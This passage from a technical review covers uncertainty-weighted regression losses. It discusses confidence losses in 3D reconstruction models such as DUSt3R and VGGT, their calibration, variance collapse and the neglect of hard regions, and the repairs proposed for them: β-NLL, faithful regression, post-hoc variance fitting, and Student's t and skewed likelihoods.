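The loss is still in use in 2026. In *VGGT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to hundreds of photographs at once and called the loss an "aleatoric-uncertainty loss". They also apply the confidence to errors in the depth differences between neighbouring pixels, so VGGT's confidence reflects the sum of two errors. Its successor, *VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), was trained on 15 times as much labelled data. It still outputs a depth and a confidence for every pixel and keeps this loss for depth. *Refin3R* and *Click3R*, both from November 2026, use DUSt3R's form with $\alpha=0.2$. *R³* (2026) extends the weighting to the position and rotation of the camera, with a separate confidence for each pair of images. *EndoVGGT* (2026), which reconstructs surgical scenes, uses the Gaussian form, in which the confidence multiplies the squared error.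 It adds an unweighted squared error, which has the same purpose as DUSt3R's lower limit.

The driving model in *Learning to Drive is a Free Gift* (2026) is an exception. It learns its 3D points with a plain absolute error, and a separate loss trains its confidence to predict whether the error at each pixel is below a threshold, so the confidence does not affect the weight of a pixel in the loss for the points. Refin3R also leaves out the confidence for one of its branches, which it trains only at pixels where an older geometric method has located a point.

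### What the ablations show

*Fast3R* (2025) offers the intuition that weighting by confidence should help with label noise. This is the usual reason for the weighting, and the same one Kendall and Gal gave. Laser scans often miss glass and thin structures, and errors in aligning cameras shift the labels relative to the image.

The ablations published with the best-known systems tested parts other than the weighting. For DUSt3R, Wang and colleagues tested the pretraining and the image resolution. For VGGT, Wang and colleagues tested the arrangement of the attention layers and the benefit of learning several tasks together. Removing the whole depth loss raised VGGT's average error in reconstructing 3D points from 0.709 to 0.727, but this is weak evidence about the weighting, because the point loss still included it. *MapAnything* (2025) compares ways of representing the scene and of training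 on different inputs.

*Confidence-aware Monocular Depth Estimation for Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. It reports that a confidence-aware loss and a confidence output each improved every accuracy measure, and that using both worked best. However, its confidence depends on a constant that the researchers set by hand after comparing several values, so the result is only indirect evidence about a weight that the network learns by itself. Kendall and Gal's Make3D comparison, which found better relative error but unchanged RMS error, is still one of the few published tests of the learned weight.

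Other choices suggest that developers do not trust the weighting alone to deal with bad labels. MapAnything applies it to only one of its losses, ignores the 5% of pixels with the largest errors in some of the others, and uses a robust loss for all its regression targets. *Depth Anything 3* (2025) trains with a confidence-weighted absolute error but describes real depth labels as often noisy and incomplete. Its developers first trained a "teacher" network on synthetic images, whose depths are exact. After 120,000 of the main network's 200,000 training steps, they replaced the original labels with the teacher's depths, scaled to match the real measurements. Attenuation can only reduce the harm from a bad label, while replacing the label gives the network something correct to learn from.

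### How far to trust the confidence

Programs that build on these models also use the confidence after training. DUSt3R's own procedure for combining many photographs weights each point by its confidence. Other pipelines drop every point below a fixed confidence threshold, and one converts the confidence into the standard deviation of a depth estimate.

Hillemann, Langendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quality of VGGT*, evaluated VGGT on 15 scenes with precisely measured geometry. VGGT's "uncertainty" maps actually contain confidences, so a large value means low uncertainty. Removing the least confident points clearly improved the reconstruction from VGGT's point maps, and any threshold between 1.2 and 5 gave similar results. They recommend 2.0 because the raw output $x$ is negative below it, which they consider meaningless. But $x=0$ has no special role in the loss, so the similar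 results between 1.2 and 5 are a better justification. Filtering had only a minor effect on the points computed from VGGT's depth maps, which they attribute to poor confidence predictions.

The confidence works much less well as a measurement of error. Deng and colleagues examined seven released models on 13 data sets, with almost 28 billion pixels in total. They converted each confidence into the average error it implies, $\alpha/C$, and compared this with the actual error. Within a single image, pixels with a higher implied error tended to have a higher actual error, with a median rank correlation of 0.43 (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation). But the actual error was 2.4 times the implied one in the median case.

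The overconfidence was worst where the models were most confident. For MASt3R, a successor to DUSt3R, the actual error was about twice the error implied by its confidence at the low end of the confidence range and 15 times the implied error at the top. Intervals meant to contain 90% of the errors contained 71% for DUSt3R and 29% for MASt3R.

Incomplete training could have caused this, so Deng and colleagues resumed training the released DUSt3R on one of its original data sets. The actual error there began at 2.79 times the implied error and fell to 1.10 times after roughly 300 updates. The loss therefore works as expected in theory on the data the network is currently training on. When they trained a new confidence output on top of DUSt3R's frozen layers, it was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on held-out frames. Nix and Weigend swapped their two halves of data to avoid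 this kind of error. Overconfidence also depends on how a model rescales the scene. For MASt3R on one data set, a mismatch in scaling between training and use explained more than half of it.

Noisy ground truth does not explain the gap. DUSt3R was just as overconfident on synthetic scenes with exact depths, and a generous allowance for measurement error accounted for at most 12.7% of the failures. Models with other designs also estimated their errors poorly. For Marigold, 90% intervals based on the spread of ten sampled predictions contained only 17% to 41% of the errors. UniDepth v2, which learns to predict the size of its own error directly, overestimated it by a factor of 3 to 34.

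Deng and colleagues corrected much of the problem afterwards by raising the implied error to a power and multiplying it by a constant, with both numbers fitted for each model and data set. On new scenes from the same data set, this reduced the median discrepancy from a factor of 2.4 to 1.11. With numbers fitted on other data sets, the discrepancy was 1.35. The intervals then had the right coverage over a whole data set, but coverage was still off by more than five percentage points for two thirds of the scenes. They found that scenes differ in the shape as well as the scale of their error distributions, so even the right scale for each scene did not correct every interval.

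## 2018 to 2026: why networks with a variance output train badly, and the repairs

Networks with a variance output can train badly even when the label noise is exactly Gaussian. The expected Gaussian loss has its minimum at the true mean and variance, but training takes small steps on a finite set of labels and may not reach it. One failure is variance collapse, in which the network fits its training labels exactly and the predicted variance shrinks toward zero. Another is the neglect of hard regions, in which the network predicts a high variance wherever it has not yet learned the mean, and the loss then gives those inputs so little weight that the network may never learn the mean there. Nix and Weigend designed their data swap and three training phases to avoid both problems, but most current methods train the mean and variance outputs together on the same labels.

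### Variance collapse

For a residual $r$ and a predicted variance $v$, the derivative of the Gaussian loss with respect to the variance is $(v-r^2)/(2v^2)$. A large enough network can eventually fit every training label exactly, noise included. Then $r=0$ and the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = \frac{1}{2v},$$

which is positive for every $v$, so each step lowers the variance. The derivative also grows as $v$ shrinks, and Jordahn and colleagues note that the collapse therefore speeds up. If the network outputs $\log v$, the derivative with respect to that output settles at ½ instead. The log-variance then falls at a steady rate, the variance shrinks exponentially, and the training loss improves without end.

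The damage appears on new labels. Suppose the true standard deviation of the Kinect's readings at 5 metres is 36 millimetres and a collapsed network predicts 0.36 millimetres. Even with a perfect mean, its average loss on new readings is about 5,000, compared with 5.0 for the correct standard deviation.

Jordahn and colleagues measured the effect on QM9, a standard collection of about 130,000 small molecules with calculated properties. For the energy of a molecule's highest occupied electron orbital, a network trained with the Gaussian loss had an average loss of 281 on test molecules. They then multiplied all its predicted variances by a single constant $\gamma$, fitted on 10,000 molecules outside the training set. With the predictions fixed, the loss as a function of $\gamma$ is, apart from constants,

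$$\frac12\left[\log\gamma + \frac1\gamma\cdot\text{average of }\frac{r^2}{v}\right],$$

so the best $\gamma$ is the average of $r^2/v$ on the held-out molecules. Rescaling brought the test loss down from 281 to −1.94, which implies that the squared residuals had averaged nearly 600 times the predicted variances.

Multiplying every variance by one constant can repair so much because the collapse often leaves the order of the variances intact. For six of the ten properties, the molecules with the largest predicted variances were still mostly the ones with the largest errors. The exceptions were four total energies of the molecule, for which the rescaled variances were almost the same for every molecule.

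Stopping early also limits the collapse. On California house prices, where training stopped soon after it began, rescaling lowered the loss from 0.68 to 0.55. A fixed lower limit on the variance, like the one Nix and Weigend set for the laser, is a cruder safeguard. Without such a limit, training may never converge when the network can fit the data very precisely.

### The neglect of hard regions

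Nix and Weigend had warned that weighting by $1/v$ too early leads to bad solutions, but they gave no experiment. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, by Maximilian Seitzer and colleagues, supplied a stark one. The labels follow

$$y = 0.4\sin(2\pi x) + \xi,$$

where $\xi$ is normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 at every input. A network trained with squared error fitted this curve as well as the noise allows within 100,000 updates. The same task with the Gaussian loss was still badly misfitted after 10 million. Changing the optimiser's settings did not help: after 2 million updates, no setting had brought the RMS error below 0.1, ten times the noise.

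The network first finds roughly the best straight line through the wave and raises its predicted variance to match the residuals. This state is stable because errors above and below the line balance. Eventually the random choice of training points upsets the balance, and the network begins to fit the curve from one end. The predicted variance drops there, and the weights on the training points become very uneven.

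The average squared residual is about 0.08 where the prediction is still a flat line through the middle of the wave, and 0.0001 where the network has fitted the curve and only noise remains. Once the variance output matches these values, a point in the fitted region has 800 times the weight of one in the misfitted region. The gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted mean has magnitude $r/v$, the size of the residual divided by the predicted variance. This is 3.5 for a typical misfitted point, with a residual of 0.28, and 100 for a typical well-fitted point, whose residual of 0.01 is pure noise.

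Seitzer and colleagues describe this as a change in the training data. Weighting each point by $1/v$ has the same average effect on the mean as using squared error and drawing points with probability proportional to $1/v$. In their experiment, each point in the misfitted region had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being drawn, compared with 1 in 1,000 under uniform sampling. The hidden layer's features were also nearly linear in the input in that region, so the network needed many updates there to produce a curve but got very few.

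The loss is about 3.3 lower per label at the true curve than at the flat line, so a better solution exists but training fails to reach it.

The same thing happened on a simulated task of predicting how a sliding object moves. The network fitted most points very accurately but ignored a minority by predicting high variance for them, which reduced their weight in the loss. Those points were the most important, because they recorded the object's physical interactions. Kendall and Gal presented the weighting as protection against bad labels because a low weight is appropriate when high variance reflects noise, but it is harmful when the variance reflects a part of the problem that the network has yet to learn.

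### β-NLL: a dial between two losses

Seitzer and colleagues' repair multiplies each point's loss by a power of its own predicted variance:

$$\mathcal{L}_\beta = \lfloor v^{\beta}\rfloor\cdot\frac12\left[\log v + \frac{r^2}{v}\right].$$

They call it β-NLL, where NLL stands for negative log-likelihood. The brackets $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ mark a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat the enclosed value as a constant when computing derivatives. The two derivatives are then

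$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_\beta}{\partial m} = -\frac{r}{v^{1-\beta}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_\beta}{\partial v} = \frac{v-r^2}{2v^{2-\beta}}.$$

With $\beta=0$ this is the Gaussian loss. With $\beta=1$ the derivative with respect to the mean is $-r$, as in squared error, while the predicted variance still moves toward the squared residual. Values in between shrink the differences in weight. On the sine curve, the ratio of 800 becomes 28 at $\beta=0.5$ and 1 at $\beta=1$.

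Without the stop-gradient, the loss at $\beta=1$ would be $\frac12[v\log v + r^2]$, which is smallest at $v=1/e\approx0.37$ whatever the residual, so the variance output would learn nothing about the noise. Because of the extra factor $v^\beta$, the value of β-NLL does not measure how good a model is, so the paper advises monitoring training with the ordinary Gaussian loss.

Weakening the weights loses some of their benefit when the variances are right. For the two instruments with standard deviations of 1.4 and 36 millimetres, the weights at $\beta=0.5$ are proportional to one over the standard deviation. The average then has a typical error of 1.9 millimetres, compared with just under 1.4 for weighting by $1/v$ and 18 for the equal weights of $\beta=1$. Half-strength weighting keeps most of the statistical gain, at least in this example. Seitzer and colleagues recommend $\beta=0.5$ as a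 starting point, based on their experiments.

The clearest of these is a simulated robot arm that picks up and places objects. The network uses the current state and the robot's action to predict how the object will move. The table shows averages over five runs with the best settings for each loss.

| Loss | RMS error | Log-likelihood (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian loss ($\beta=0$) | 0.00163 | 18.7 |
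| $\beta=0.25$ | 0.00102 | 24.4 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 0.00096 | 24.7 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.00102 | 21.3 |
| Squared error | 0.00103 | – |

At $\beta=0.5$ the error was 41% lower than with the Gaussian loss and slightly lower than with squared error. The log-likelihood also varied much more between runs with the Gaussian loss, with a standard deviation of 7.3, compared with 0.08 at $\beta=0.5$.

Other results are more modest. For depth prediction on NYUv2, the RMS error fell from 0.385 to 0.379, but the log-likelihood got worse, from −4.5 to −7.5. On 12 small regression data sets, squared error was most accurate or statistically tied for most accurate on all 12, while $\beta=0.5$ was on seven and the Gaussian loss on five. On the smallest, a yacht data set with 308 rows, the error with $\beta=0.5$ was nearly twice the error with the Gaussian loss.

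β-NLL also does nothing to stop variance collapse. When $r=0$, its derivative for the variance is $1/(2v^{1-\beta})$, which is still always positive. On the orbital energies in QM9, β-NLL had a test loss of 62 before rescaling, better than 281 but still useless.

### Leaving the mean untouched

Even at $\beta=1$, the variance output can affect the mean if the two outputs share hidden layers, because the variance output's derivatives also change the shared weights. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) set a stricter standard in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*. They call a network faithful if adding a variance output doesn't make its predicted means less accurate.

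Their method makes two changes to the derivatives. It multiplies the mean's derivative by the predicted variance, which cancels the $1/v$, and it blocks the variance output's derivatives from reaching the shared layers. Let $z$ be the last shared layer. An equivalent loss is

$$\frac12(y-m)^2 + \frac12\left[\log v(\lfloor z\rfloor) + \frac{(y-\lfloor m\rfloor)^2}{v(\lfloor z\rfloor)}\right].$$

The first term trains the mean and the shared layers, and the second trains only the variance output. The mean and the shared layers get the same gradients as under squared error, so a network trained this way has the same weights for the mean after every step as one trained with squared error, if both use the same random numbers.

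On 11 small data sets, with labels scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the faithful network was always the most accurate or statistically tied for most accurate. This was true of the Gaussian loss on only one data set. The largest gap was on ship propulsion data, where the RMS error was 0.533 with the Gaussian loss and 0.025 with either squared error or the faithful method. Both changes were needed to reach 0.025, since the rescaling alone gave 0.207 and the blocking alone gave 0.581.

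With this design, the mean can never be better than under squared error, even when weighting by the noise would help. Stirn and colleagues saw this when predicting how well different guide molecules work with Cas13, a system that reduces a gene's activity by destroying its RNA. Repeated measurements in these data vary a good deal, and β-NLL at $\beta=0.5$ had a lower error than squared error (0.286 compared with 0.294).

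The variance can still collapse, because the second term is the ordinary Gaussian loss on training residuals. On about 500 Boston house prices, the faithful network's average log-likelihood on held-out rows was −17.4, compared with −0.97 from predicting a variance of 1 for every house.

The faithful method also does not train the shared layers to predict the variance, a danger that Jordahn and colleagues illustrate in an example with two input features. In their molecular tests, the method had a worse loss than a constant variance on six of the ten properties, even after rescaling.

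Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, go a step further in the same direction. They study tasks in which some label values are rare, such as estimating age from photographs with few pictures of very old people, and argue that the Gaussian loss gives these examples the weakest corrections. Their loss for the mean is

$$\frac12\big(1+w(y)\lfloor\sigma\rfloor\big)(y-m)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the predicted standard deviation and $w(y)$ is larger for rarer labels. A high predicted variance now increases a point's weight. Together with a second loss that arranges the hidden features, this cut the average error for rare ages from 13.4 years under squared error to 9.9. For common ages the error rose slightly, from 6.7 to 7.0.

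The main comparisons leave out the plain Gaussian loss, so they provide no direct evidence that it neglects rare examples. Giving examples more weight as their predicted standard deviation rises is also risky when the variance reflects noise. If we weighted the two instruments in proportion to their standard deviations, their average would have a typical error of 35 millimetres, almost as bad as using the worse instrument alone.

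### Split training, priors and natural parameters

Nicki Skafte and colleagues had tried another way to separate the two outputs in 2019. As Jordahn and colleagues describe it, they train only the mean at first, then alternate between updating the mean and updating the variance. Because one output is always frozen, the variance learns from fixed squared residuals and the mean is trained with fixed weights on its squared errors. The mean's updates still contain the factor $1/v$, however, so the method depends on the first stage having already fitted the hard regions, and the user has to choose how long that stage lasts.

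Fully training a network to predict the mean, and then training a separate one for the variance, avoids the weighting. Stirn and colleagues count this as faithful, but they note that someone has to monitor the first network for convergence and that stopping it too soon gives poor results. The second network also has to relearn features that the first already has, such as edge detectors for images.

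A prior on the variance mainly helps with collapse. Andrew Stirn and David Knowles (2020) have the network predict a distribution over the precision, which is one over the variance, instead of a single variance. The loss penalizes departures from a distribution chosen in advance, which discourages both extremely small and extremely large variances.

A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose every label comes with $\nu$ imaginary residuals of size $s$. The variance that minimises the loss for one label is then

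$$v = \frac{r^2+\nu s^2}{1+\nu}.$$

With $\nu=1$ and $s=36$ millimetres, a residual of zero gives a standard deviation of 25 millimetres instead of zero. The result now depends partly on $s$, which somebody has to choose.

Seitzer and colleagues tested four variants of the method on the robot task. Three reached log-likelihoods of about 29, better than any setting of β-NLL, but all four had larger errors than β-NLL at $\beta=0.5$. The method also needs random sampling at every training step, and one variant takes about twice as long to train. Another proposed stabiliser is a Student's t distribution, which is closely related because integrating over the unknown variance produces one.

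Alexander Immer and colleagues (2023) change what the network outputs. Instead of $m$ and $v$, it produces the natural parameters of the normal distribution, which up to constant factors are $a=m/v$ and $b=1/v$. The Gaussian loss in these terms is

$$\frac12\,b\,y^2 - a\,y + \frac{a^2}{2b} - \frac12\log b,$$

and its derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial a} = m-y, \qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial b} = \frac12\big(y^2-m^2-v\big).$$

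The factor $1/v$ no longer appears in either derivative. The first is the prediction error, and the second compares the squared label with the average squared label that the model predicts.

The drawback is that the mean is now a ratio, $a/b$, so an error in either output changes it. The outputs can also cover a wide range. For the Kinect, $a$ is about 510 for a wall at 1 metre and 3.9 for one at 5 metres, a 130-fold change for a fivefold change in distance. Immer and colleagues combined this form with a Bayesian procedure that sets the strength of regularisation from the training data. Jordahn and colleagues tested the loss alone and found that it performed about as well as the ordinary Gaussian loss on molecules. It did not prevent collapse either, and its loss on the orbital energies was 264 before rescaling.

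### Separate penalties for the mean and the variance

Penalising large weights is the standard way to stop a network from fitting noise. In *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) used separate networks for the mean and the precision, each with its own penalty. They trained many pairs, varying the total penalty and its split between the two networks, and found that the fit changed abruptly at certain settings.

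With too little penalty, the mean passes through the labels and the predicted variance goes to zero. With most of the penalty on the mean, the mean flattens to a constant and the variance output fits every deviation from it as noise. Heavy penalties on both make both constant. The two networks fit the data sensibly in a fairly narrow region between these. When the overall penalty is weak, even a tiny penalty on the mean can switch the model from passing through every label to predicting a flat line.

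Penalising only the mean is not enough, because even a completely flat prediction can happen to equal one of the labels, and an unpenalised variance can then shrink to zero at that point. A follow-up paper, *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2025), turns this into a general result about smooth functions instead of particular networks.

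Without penalties, the loss has no minimum. At a minimum, both derivatives would be zero, but the derivative for the mean, $-r/v$, is zero only if $r=0$, and the derivative for the variance is zero only if $v=r^2$. Together these require $v=0$, which the loss does not allow. The paper also proves that penalising only one of the two functions leaves the loss with no lower bound.

Penalising both functions is thus necessary, but in this theory it is not sufficient, because the penalties apply only to how steeply each function changes. A mean that follows the labels exactly incurs a finite penalty, and a precision that is equally large at every input incurs none, so raising the precision can lower the loss without limit. The proof that a solution exists therefore adds an upper limit on the precision, which is equivalent to a lower limit on the variance.

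The 2023 paper suggests searching along one diagonal line across the map, which should always pass through the sensible area. With 20 values for each penalty, this takes 20 training runs instead of 400. In most of its tests, the models chosen this way did better than β-NLL, often by a large margin. On yacht data scaled to unit variance, their mean squared error was 0.01, compared with 340 for β-NLL.

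An error of 340 means the baseline failed outright, because always predicting the average label would score about 1. Stirn and colleagues trained β-NLL on the same data set, also scaled to unit variance, and got a squared error of about 0.0005. Their β-NLL networks also had lower errors than the diagonal search on the concrete and Boston housing data. The experimental set-ups differ, but the margins in the 2023 comparison are probably due more to how the baseline was run than to β-NLL itself.

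Twenty runs are also too many for a very large model. Jordahn and colleagues question whether the mean should have a heavier penalty, since very large networks often keep improving on new data after they have fitted every training label exactly.

### Do hard regions still get neglected?

Jordahn and colleagues compared the main methods and did not see the optimisation problems that most of these repairs address. They trained each network until its mean stopped improving on held-out data, then rescaled the variances on the same data. Under this procedure, the means from the ordinary Gaussian loss were close to those from squared error. Compared with squared error, the Gaussian loss gave an average error 7% higher on the molecules' internal energy at room temperature, about 5% lower on the orbital energies, and about 6% lower on California house prices.

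Their explanation is that earlier researchers may have stopped training too early. Variance collapse makes the Gaussian loss on validation data rise while the mean is still improving. A researcher who uses that loss to decide when to stop then keeps a network with a half-trained mean and blames the optimisation.

This explanation is plausible for some reported failures but not for the sine curve, where the network had 10 million updates. Network size is a better candidate there. Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks and higher learning rates tended to do better with the Gaussian loss, and Jordahn and colleagues studied networks large enough to fit all their training labels. Low noise alone does not seem to cause the failure, because the Gaussian loss trained the mean well on QM9, whose labels come from quantum-chemical calculations and contain almost no random error.

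The evidence for neglect is therefore strong for small networks and weak for large ones that train for a long time. Training the same network with squared error is a way to check a particular case. If that network predicts the mean clearly better than the one trained with the Gaussian loss, β-NLL at $\beta=0.5$ is a repair that adds no computation. Variance collapse is not in dispute, and none of the changes to the derivatives fixes it, so the variances need held-out data either way.

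### Fitting the variance afterwards

If held-out data are necessary anyway, they can also train the variance output. Jordahn and colleagues start from a network trained with squared error and freeze it. They then fit a variance output with the Gaussian loss on labels that the mean has not seen. This is close to Nix and Weigend's Phase II, but without the joint training that followed it, and with a much simpler variance output. For a layer $l$ with values $z_l$, it is

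$$v_l(x) = \log\big(1+e^{\,w_l\cdot z_l(x)}\big),$$

where the weights $w_l$ are the only thing to learn and the outer function keeps the result positive.

They fit a separate variance output on each of several layers, because the last layer may have lost the information that the variance depends on. For the energy gap between two electron orbitals, an output on the last layer alone gave a test loss of 38, compared with −1.37 for one on an earlier layer. In most cases the last layer still contained the information, but in a form that a weighted sum could not extract. A small extra network on that layer usually eliminated the difference in loss, though it failed badly when its weight penalty was poorly chosen.

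The final prediction averages all the layers' normal distributions, which have the same mean but different variances. The table shows the average Gaussian loss on test data for some of the data sets, with the corresponding loss of the averaged distribution in the last column. Lower is better. All the methods trained in one go have had their variances rescaled.

| Target | Constant variance | Gaussian loss | Natural parameters | β-NLL | Faithful | Fitted afterwards |
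|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisability | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.29 | −1.40 | −0.67 | −1.04 |
| Highest occupied orbital energy | −1.69 | −1.94 | −1.91 | −1.92 | −1.72 | −1.96 |
| Internal energy at 0 K | −2.85 | −2.93 | −2.98 | −2.86 | −2.32 | −3.46 |
| Free energy | −2.74 | −2.84 | −2.85 | −2.90 | −1.48 | −3.16 |
| California house prices | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

Fitting the variance afterwards gave the best loss on nine of the ten molecular properties. β-NLL did clearly better on the tenth, polarisability, which measures how easily an electric field distorts a molecule's electron cloud. The cause seems to be a poorly fitted mean, which fitting the variance afterwards leaves unchanged. The squared-error network had an average error of 0.077, against 0.043 for β-NLL, and results varied widely between the three runs. The faithful method, which should train its mean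 exactly as squared error does, had an error of 0.050, so one unlucky run probably explains much of the gap. β-NLL was also better on California house prices.

Part of the advantage on the other properties may come from averaging normal distributions with different variances, which gives the prediction heavier tails than a single normal distribution and helps when some errors are unusually large. When Jordahn and colleagues instead fed all the layers into one variance output, so that the prediction was a single normal distribution, the results were much less reliable. For the molecules' enthalpy, this version had a loss of −1.20, compared with −2.85 for the Gaussian loss and −3.46 for the average over layers (lower is better).

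The method needs little data and little computing. On the internal energy at room temperature, it needed only 200 held-out molecules to beat the networks trained in one go. Fitting the variance outputs took about an hour on an ordinary processor, while training one of those networks took about 16 hours on a graphics processor.

Adding a variance output without retraining is most useful for models that are too expensive to retrain. Jordahn and colleagues added variance outputs to UMA and AllScAIP, two models trained on 100 million molecules to predict molecular energies, using 10,000 held-out molecules for each model. Replacing a constant variance with these outputs lowered the loss from 0.29 to −1.36 for UMA and from −0.35 to −1.94 for AllScAIP, without changing the predicted energies. Averaging over layers mattered here as well, since a single output fed by all of UMA's layers had a loss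 of 2.07, worse than the constant variance.

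## Other noise shapes and losses, from mixture networks to Student's t

The repairs to training keep the Gaussian loss or a close relative of it, but other researchers have changed the assumed noise shape. They still follow Nix and Weigend's method, in which the network outputs the parameters of a chosen distribution for each input and is trained to minimise the negative log-likelihood. However, the Gaussian loss recovers the mean and variance whatever the shape of the noise, while most other losses recover them only if the assumed shape is right or nearly right.

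### Laplace: a median and an average distance

The Laplace loss that Kendall and Gal used for depth, $|r|/b+\log b$, fits a location $m$ and a scale $b$. With enough data, $m$ becomes the median of the labels and $b$ becomes their average absolute distance from it.

The exponential waiting times from earlier have a mean of 10 minutes. Their median is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ times the mean, so the network would predict 6.9 minutes. The average distance from the median is also 6.9 minutes, so the implied standard deviation, $\sqrt2\,b$, is 9.8 minutes. This is close to the true value of 10 only by coincidence. For normal noise, the implied standard deviation is 13% too large.

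Whether the median is acceptable depends on the use. Half of all waits are shorter than 6.9 minutes, which is useful to a single passenger. Someone planning for a hundred waits needs the mean, because the waits will add up to about 1,000 minutes, not 690.

### Student's t: a loss that discounts large errors

For Student's t distribution the network outputs a location $m$ and a scale $\tau$, and sometimes also the degrees of freedom $\nu$. Apart from terms that depend only on $\nu$, the loss is

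$$\frac{\nu+1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{r^2}{\nu\tau^2}\right)+\log\tau .$$

If the network also outputs $\nu$, the terms that depend on $\nu$ have to stay in the loss. As $\nu$ grows, the loss approaches the Gaussian one. The variance exists only for $\nu$ above 2, where it equals $\tau^2\nu/(\nu-2)$, so $\tau$ is not the standard deviation. With $\nu = 5$, the standard deviation is $1.29\tau$.

The derivative with respect to the location is

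$$-\frac{(\nu+1)\,r}{\nu\tau^2+r^2}.$$

For a residual of 10, a scale $\tau$ of 1 and $\nu = 5$ degrees of freedom, the gradient of the Student's t loss with respect to the predicted mean has size $60/105$, or 0.57, compared with 10 for the Gaussian loss with a variance of 1. The gradient is largest at a residual of about 2.2, where it is 1.34, and then shrinks to only 0.06 at a residual of 100. The derivative with respect to $\log\tau$ is −4.7 for the residual of 10 and can never go below $-\nu$, which is −5 here. The corresponding derivative for the Gaussian loss is −99.

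A label that is very wrong therefore has almost no effect on the prediction. But a correct label in a region the network has not yet learned also has a large residual, and the loss downweights it just as much.

Averaging a normal distribution over an uncertain variance also produces a t distribution. Stirn and colleagues trace the use of t distributions in variance networks to work from 2018 and 2019 that aimed to stabilise training. They found that their own changes to the gradients also improved networks with t outputs a lot, so those changes are still useful with a t loss.

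Tran, Duong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Estimation of Causal Heteroscedastic Noise Models*, use a network that predicts the degrees of freedom for each input. It outputs $a>1$ and $b>0$, which give $\nu=2a$ and $\tau^2=b/a$. Since $\nu>2$, the variance always exists. Many combinations of scale and tail weight fit a small data set about equally well, so they add a penalty, the average of $(\nu/(\nu-2))^2$. The penalty is 9 at 3 degrees of freedom and 1.6 at 10, which pushes the network toward nearly Gaussian shapes unless the data support heavier tails. They use the model to infer which of two variables causes the other, and report better overall results than with a Gaussian likelihood on 13 benchmarks. The benchmarks score only the causal direction, so these results are indirect evidence about the noise estimates.

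### Does the t loss predict better?

The most useful direct comparison is in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, which tested a t output alongside β-NLL. The t output had the best log-likelihood, or was statistically tied for it, on 10 of the 12 small regression data sets, compared with three for the Gaussian loss. On RMS error, the t output and the Gaussian loss were each best or tied on five.

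On the largest of these data sets, which has 45,730 rows on protein structure, the t output improved the average log-likelihood from −2.80 to −2.56 (higher is better) but worsened the RMS error from 4.49 to 4.76. The same happened in a network that generates images of handwritten digits, where the log-likelihood rose from 2,116 to 4,291 and the error rose from 0.237 to 0.273.

On the simulated robot arm the t output did help the mean, at least compared with the Gaussian loss:

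| Loss | RMS error | Log-likelihood (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian loss | 0.00163 | 18.7 |
| β-NLL, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.00096 | 24.7 |
| Student's t | 0.00117 | 30.4 |
| Squared error | 0.00103 | – |

Even here, plain squared error was more accurate. Seitzer and colleagues suspect that the t output scores well on likelihood because it allows for errors in the variance estimate. The results fit this explanation. A better likelihood from a t output therefore does not show that the labels have heavy tails, because the noise may be Gaussian and the predicted variances poor.

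Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions*, tested this on noise of known shape. They generated datasets of 300, 3,000 or 30,000 points with labels $y=x^3+\varepsilon$. The noise $\varepsilon$ had a standard deviation of 3 and was either normal, skewed (gamma) or heavy-tailed (Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom). They trained networks of four shapes with a normal, a skew-normal (a normal distribution tilted to one side) and a t likelihood, 30 times each.

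The likelihood that matched the noise did not always perform best. With 300 points and normal noise, the Gaussian likelihood was mostly ahead. With 3,000 points or more, the t likelihood was significantly better than both the Gaussian and the skew-normal in 32 of 48 comparisons, and no likelihood was significantly best in the other 16. The t likelihood's lead did not depend on the noise being heavy-tailed. The skew-normal never performed best, even on skewed noise.

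These networks have no variance output, however, which may limit how far the result carries over. Hsia and colleagues train Bayesian networks, whose weights have probability distributions. At each training step they draw ten sets of weights and use the average and standard deviation of the ten resulting predictions as the location and scale of the likelihood. Because a scale computed from ten draws is uncertain, the correct distribution for the next draw, if the draws are normal, is a t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. This probably explains part of the t likelihood's advantage on normal noise. The t likelihood is less useful for a network that learns its variance from thousands of neighbouring residuals.

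Their larger tests, with 20 inputs and five outputs, also contain exceptions to the paper's main claim. With strongly skewed lognormal noise and 10,000 points, the Gaussian likelihood had lower squared error than the t likelihood in all eight comparisons, although the t likelihood usually had better CRPS. Hsia and colleagues explain that because the t distribution is symmetric, it shifts its location toward the long tail to accommodate the extreme labels. The direction of this shift is doubtful, since a t distribution fitted to skewed noise normally sits closer to the bulk of the labels than the mean does. Either way, its location is not the mean. On two real data sets, of power-plant output and German electricity demand, the t likelihood had significantly better CRPS in 17 of 18 settings. Calibration looked similar for all three likelihoods.

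They fixed the degrees of freedom at 5 after a trial with 2 failed, giving a squared error of 424 compared with about 1. That failure is not evidence about very heavy tails, because it came from their formula for the scale. The formula multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{(\nu-2)/\nu}$, which is zero at $\nu=2$, so the scale shrank to the constant of 0.00001 that they add for numerical stability.

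### Skewed noise, and Tukey's transform step by step

House prices and waiting times reach further upward than downward, and neither the normal, the Laplace nor the t distribution can represent this. The skew-normal adds one parameter $\alpha$ for the tilt. Its density is

$$\frac{2}{\omega}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{y-\xi}{\omega}\right)\Phi\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{y-\xi}{\omega}\right),$$

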